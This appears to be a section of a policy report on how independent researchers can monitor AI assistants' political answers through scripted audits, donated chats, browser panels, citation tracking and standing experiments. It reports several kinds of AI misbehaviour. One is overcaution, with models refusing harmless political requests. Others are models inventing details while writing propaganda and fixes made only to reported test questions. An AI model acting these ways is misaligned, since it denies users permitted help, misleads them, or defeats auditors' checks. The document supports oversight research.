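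A provider could publish its assistant's standing instructions, as xAI promised to do for Grok, with the date of every change. This is some of the most useful information a provider could disclose, and outsiders could follow the changes without seeing users' private messages. But they would have to trust that the published version is the one in use, and the instructions would not reveal a slant that came from training.

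## What outsiders can measure without the provider

Outside researchers don't need help from the companies that run AI assistants to find out what the assistants say. They can ask fixed questions and score the answers, collect conversations that users donate, or track which websites the assistants cite. They need an experiment to find out whether the answers change anyone's mind. A university can afford all of these methods, but none of them shows how many people received a particular answer.

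### Scripted audits

In a scripted audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to several AI systems and score the answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, ran one in June, before the 2026 midterms. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports 2,400 answers from six assistants, each asked 20 questions about voting in each of ten states, in both English and Spanish.

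Fifteen of the questions for each state were ones a voter might ask, for example about postal voting or identity documents. The other five were leading questions built on false or misleading claims, such as those about voting machines. The researchers used official sources to write complete answers to the voters' questions. An AI then marked possible errors in each reply, and seven analysts scored the replies.

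The assistants' answers to voters' questions were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English and 55% of the time in Spanish. In English, 12% of the answers were wrong or out of date. Meta's assistant twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The assistants rejected most of the false claims, and none endorsed more than 4%.

Audits can be quick. NewsGuard found three AI tools repeating the false accusation against James Talarico within a day of its appearance. But auditors can't find a slant on a subject they didn't think to ask about.

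### Choosing what to ask

The answers in an audit are a sample, so the result depends on which wordings, languages, supposed users and dates the researchers choose.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends its mix of neutral, leading and malicious prompts by saying that all three kinds of user exist. That justifies testing all three, but averaging the results makes sense only if a third of real questions come from malicious users.

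NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. It tested only ten claims, so the figure could move by several points between quarters just because the new claims are easier or harder to debunk. NewsGuard doesn't give each chatbot's score because it considers the problem industry-wide. But the scores would be useful to voters because accuracy can differ widely between chatbots. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, accuracy in English ranged from 61% for Meta's assistant to 89% for OpenAI's.

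Researchers also have to decide whether to ask more questions or to repeat the same ones. An assistant can answer the same question differently each time, and Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend asking it 15 to 25 times. For an overall error rate, however, repeats are a poor use of money:

*typical error² = (spread between questions)² ÷ questions + (spread between repeats)² ÷ total answers*

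Suppose the spread is 40 points between questions and 20 points between repeats of the same question, and researchers can collect only 100 answers. The typical error is about 13 points if they ask ten questions ten times each, but about 4.5 points if they ask 100 questions once each. Repeats are worthwhile when researchers want to know whether the answer to one question has changed since last week.

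A study that tries to cover everything soon produces too many answers to score by hand. If de la Fuente and colleagues had run their test 15 times for each of three kinds of user, they would have had 108,000 answers instead of 2,400. Collecting that many might cost only hundreds or a few thousand dollars, but scoring them by hand would take 3,600 hours at two minutes an answer. Researchers therefore increasingly have an AI score the answers and check a sample themselves. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for the leading questions and judged the AI's scores to be between 92% and 100% accurate.

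### Following models over time

Researchers can't question an assistant as it was last month, so to study an election they have to start collecting answers before it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues queried 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, for a total of 12,606 prompts.

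Some of the questions were about the campaign itself. Others should have had stable answers, such as those about a candidate's voting record before 2024. If one of these stable answers changes, the likely cause is a change to the model rather than the news. Eight of the models had no internet access, so they couldn't have picked up new material online. The researchers found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some of which matched no update the company had announced.

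The study cost the researchers $33,482, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. Requests to OpenAI's models cost about 0.7 cents each. The researchers cut answers off after about 100 words, so full-length answers with web search would cost more.

A system called AI Watchman does something similar every week for refusals, cases where a model declines to answer. It draws on more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages covering 421 topics, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). In September 2025, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more questions about abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion pills. Refusals were back to normal a week later.

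Metaxa and Engler, whose project it is, say this can't prove that OpenAI changed a policy. Chance could also produce some apparent jumps. If it did so in 1% of weekly readings, 421 topics would give about four false alarms a week for each model. It is easy to read too much into a jump that coincides with a news story.

### Why a test account gets different answers

An assistant with memory saves details about a user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. A test account has no history, so the model may answer it differently than it would answer a regular user.

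Most audits don't use the consumer product. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six assistants through an API, a connection meant for software developers. An API may lack the standing instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company puts in its app. Meta offered no comparable API, so the researchers typed their questions to its assistant by hand from new accounts, disguised their location so that they appeared to be in the right state, and reset the assistant's memory after each question. They warn that Meta's results are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

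Cen and colleagues considered testing the apps but found it impractical. The companies limited how many messages an account could send, and the researchers would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier questions from affecting later answers. Instead, they added phrases such as "I am a Democrat" to their questions. All the models they examined responded to these phrases to some degree, Gemini most and GPT least. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant that way, and a stored profile could have a larger or smaller effect than these phrases did.

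Outsiders can ask real users to put the questions to their own accounts, as 160 ChatGPT users did before the midterms. This is more realistic than querying an API, but it costs more, and recruiting enough people to cover many questions is hard.

Companies can also fix the specific failures that testers report without improving the rest of the product. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing a summary. Google said it had updated some answers. Anyone who reruns the same questions will now see an improvement that may not extend to other questions. Auditors could guard against this by keeping some of their questions secret.

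### Testing whether models will write propaganda

*InfoOps Bench* deals with this problem by changing its questions every week. Its software collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It picks out the claims, removes duplicates and estimates how harmful each claim would be if many people believed it. The researchers then sample 50 of the claims rated more harmful and ask 17 models to write social media posts promoting them. They ask in four ways, from a plain request to one that casts the model as a news influencer.

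A second AI judges whether each post keeps the claim, softens it or makes it worse. In July 2026, the share of responses that neither kept nor worsened the claim ranged from 9% for Ministral 14B to 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The three Ministral models made the claim worse more than 60% of the time, often by inventing details.

The study also included two sets of comparison requests, without which readers could mistake censorship for safety. The first set was for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku produced an acceptable post for only 70% of these, so part of its high score comes from caution about politics in general. The second set was for posts making accurate claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of these, compared with 96% of the harmless requests.

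The benchmark shows which models a propagandist would find most useful. It doesn't show what those models tell ordinary users, because it includes no questions about whether a claim is true. It also uses only English and gives the models no web access. But a group could turn the benchmark's 50 new claims each week into neutral questions and find out which claims assistants were repeating while those claims were still spreading.

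### Conversations that users donate

Donated conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so participants requested their ChatGPT histories and uploaded them to the researchers' website.

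Donors received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for other files. These payments totaled at most $3,600, or less than 3 cents a conversation. The method needs no agreement with OpenAI. But half the donors lived in the United States, where the European law generally doesn't apply, so collecting conversations there depends on OpenAI continuing to let users download them.

The histories covered almost two years on average, long enough to show how people's use changed. Among conversations with more than one exchange, the share in which users took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about what to discuss next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The AI that labelled the conversations was right about 75% of the time on this task. The rise matters for persuasion because people seldom raise politics themselves, but assistants could bring it up more often if they increasingly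 choose the next topic.

People who donate their chats are not typical users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Of their 300 donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. People are also less willing to donate intimate chats. Only about one in five of the Character.ai users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed donated any.

Consent is complicated too, because donors' conversations include information about people who haven't agreed to share it. In Karnam and colleagues' collection, 12.8% of exchanges contained information about family or friends. The researchers left out the file with each donor's name and contact details, kept the rest on secure servers and promised to delete it within three years of finishing the project.

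Other studies get conversations through a company. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, which pays people who choose to share them. The researchers received the conversations without names and published only totals. Zhang and colleagues had an AI paraphrase the examples they printed. These sensible protections make slant harder to study. A paraphrase can lose the loaded word that made an answer unfair, and removing personal details can hide why the assistant gave a particular user that answer.

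Researchers can also study public collections of chatbot conversations. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* used one, WildChat, to compare conversations just before and after news organisations called the 2024 presidential election. Americans' political messages became more opinionated and more extreme afterwards, while those from other countries did not. The study examined only users' messages, but researchers could score the assistant's replies for slant in the same way. Karnam and colleagues point out that people who know their chats will be public may behave differently.

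### Browser panels, phones and voice

A browser panel is a group of people who install an extension that records or changes what they see online. The panel gives researchers data as events happen, whereas a donated history arrives months later. Zhao and colleagues used a browser panel to keep people off AI assistants for two weeks, and a similar extension could record the assistants' answers with the user's permission.

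An extension can read only what passes through the browser. Phones generally prevent one app from reading another's contents, so the extension can't read conversations in the ChatGPT or Gemini app. It can't capture speech either. Checking the account's list of conversations, as Zhao and colleagues did, can reveal some of what the extension misses, but only if the assistant keeps such a list where the browser can reach it.

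A browser panel would give a misleading picture of how people use assistants because it leaves out voice. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken exchanges, compared with 14% of the others. The panel would therefore miss many of the conversations in which users treat the assistant as a companion.

Panels cost more than donations, and they leave out people who don't use the required browser. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who mainly used Chrome. Participants got $40 a week for giving up AI, and people would presumably accept much less for only recording their conversations.

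### How many donated conversations it takes

Suppose an assistant slants 1 in 1,000 of its political answers. The chance of finding at least one slanted answer in a sample is:

*chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ*

Here *n* is the number of political answers in the sample, and researchers need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Collecting that many is harder than calculating the number, because most conversations aren't about politics.

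The number of donors needed depends on how common political conversations are. They made up 3.9% of the public conversations in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* and about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. The table is based on the assumptions that each political conversation contains one political answer and that donors resemble those of Karnam and colleagues, who averaged 461 conversations over 714 days. The last column shows how many donors researchers would need if the slant began only 30 days before an election, since each donor would have only about 19 conversations in that period.

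| Share of conversations about politics | Conversations needed | Donors, using full histories | Donors, using the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | About 77,000 | About 170 | About 4,000 |
| 0.5% | About 600,000 | About 1,300 | About 31,000 |

Paying each donor $7 for a survey and conversations would cost about $1,200 to $217,000 in total. Ordinary users have fewer conversations than these donors, so a representative sample would need to be larger.

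The calculation also assumes that the slant is spread evenly across users. If the assistant gave slanted answers to only 1 in 1,000 users, perhaps because of what it remembered about them, 170 donors would have only a 16% chance of including one of them. Researchers would need about 3,000 donors for a 95% chance, however many conversations each donor gave.

One slanted answer also proves little, since assistants make mistakes. To show that an assistant had started giving slanted answers more often, researchers would have to compare its answers from two periods. They would need about 23,500 political answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 slanted answers to 2 in 1,000.

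Donations are therefore a practical way to detect a slant that is common or lasts for years, but they would probably miss one that is brief and rare. If researchers already suspect a particular story, a scripted audit is far cheaper because they can ask the assistant about it directly.

### Tracking sources

Researchers can monitor sources by tracking what propaganda networks publish, as *InfoOps Bench* does, and by recording which sites assistants cite. If the same sites appear in both sets of records, source seeding may be working.

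NPR checked the links in AI answers and in ordinary search results against five databases of state-run and state-aligned outlets, drawn from sources including a Finnish company and the French government. AI answers cited these outlets about as often as search results did. Someone monitoring only AI answers might have blamed the assistants for a problem that search engines share.

Citations can also show whether a company favours its own services. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, only Meta's assistant tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Its answers that cited social media were wrong about as often as its other answers. Across the six assistants, accuracy had no clear relationship to the sources cited.

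When an assistant starts citing different sites, the cause might be a change to the model or new material on the web. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) suggests a way to separate the two: give every model the same search results, so that any difference in which results the models use comes from the models. For each of five questions, the study built a fixed set of ten results from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, using articles that the ongoing LLM Election Observatory had found in assistants' answers about the midterms.

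Monitoring an assistant's sources takes little effort because the links come with the answers, but the links don't account for everything the assistant says. NPR describes research at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Citations also can't show what a model learned in training, or identify propaganda that reached it through a respectable newspaper.

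### Standing experiments

A standing experiment would directly measure how assistants' answers affect people's opinions. The methods described so far measure only the answers, so researchers must guess their effect. Every few months, researchers would recruit new people, randomly assign each to one of the main assistants or to a comparison group, and ask them all to look into the same political question. They would then compare the groups' opinions.

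This would detect slant created by emphasis or by leaving facts out, without anyone having to decide which sentences are unfair. Nobody appears to run such a programme, though parts of it exist. The UK AI Security Institute's trial compared chatbots with search engines, but only once. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how language models influence users' views, measures how strongly people support proposals such as ranked-choice voting and small fines for people who don't vote. Researchers could repeat either one with each new generation of models.

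The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If answers on a 100-point scale have a typical spread of 30 points and the analysis adjusts for people's initial answers as in the earlier calculations, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups would take about 570 people in each. With four assistants and one comparison group, that is about 2,850 people a round. At the roughly $2.40 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, a round would cost about $7,000. A longer research task might cost two or three times as much.

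Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 5,100 people per group and cost at least $60,000 a round. Showing that an assistant's effect had changed since the previous round would take twice as many people in each round, because both measurements are uncertain.

Choosing the right comparison group is harder than funding the study. Comparing assistants with search engines, as the British trial did, would miss any slant the two share. Another group could read a briefing that people from several parties had approved. Even then, an assistant may move opinion towards one party by correcting a common misconception. Researchers would have to measure knowledge as well as opinion to tell this effect apart from slant.

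A standing experiment would also be too slow to detect a false story that spreads for only two days. Because participants would be looking into politics at the researchers' request, it would measure how strongly an assistant can influence people who ask it about politics, but not how many people ask on their own.

### Proposals for an independent observatory

Each research team now builds its own tools and usually stops monitoring when its funding ends. Metaxa and Engler want permanent monitoring on shared infrastructure, funded by foundations, universities and eventually the US government. They also want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits, since some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage research.

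Other proposals focus on real conversations. The NYU Center for Social Media & Politics has argued for making it easier for users to donate their conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit group, is asking researchers what data they lack so that it can propose an independent source. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes an existing one, the AI Observatory, a public platform for analysing real AI conversations. Its co-leader, Anka Reuel of Stanford, says there is no independent way to corroborate the usage reports that companies publish. Even the outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot, which covered 750,000 conversations, never saw a transcript, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*.

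*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) goes further and proposes requiring companies to share records of high-risk uses, much as financial firms report trades. Approved academics would get samples up to a fixed size, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

Those samples would need to be large to catch a rare slant. If academics received 10,000 conversations and 3.9% were political, they would have 390 political answers. If a slant affected 1 in 1,000 political answers, the chance that the sample included at least one slanted answer would be about 32%. If only 0.5% of the conversations were political, that chance would be about 5%.

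Privacy is the main objection to collecting conversations in one place. Annamalai and colleagues extracted medical details from a copy of Anthropic's system even though it published only summaries, and an observatory that held full transcripts would be a more attractive target. The 2025 proposal would add random noise to some of the records, which would make a rare slant harder to find. Scripted audits avoid the privacy problem because they involve no real users, but companies object to them for other reasons. Google told NPR that many of the answers counted as failures gave users helpful context and links.

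An observatory would also have to persuade both parties that it was fair. Metaxa and Engler doubt that political neutrality is the right goal for AI companies, partly because they consider misinformation more common on the right. They may be correct about that, but many Republicans would distrust a monitor run on that basis. Letting people from both parties write the questions would help, as would publishing the scoring rules so that sceptics could rerun the audit.
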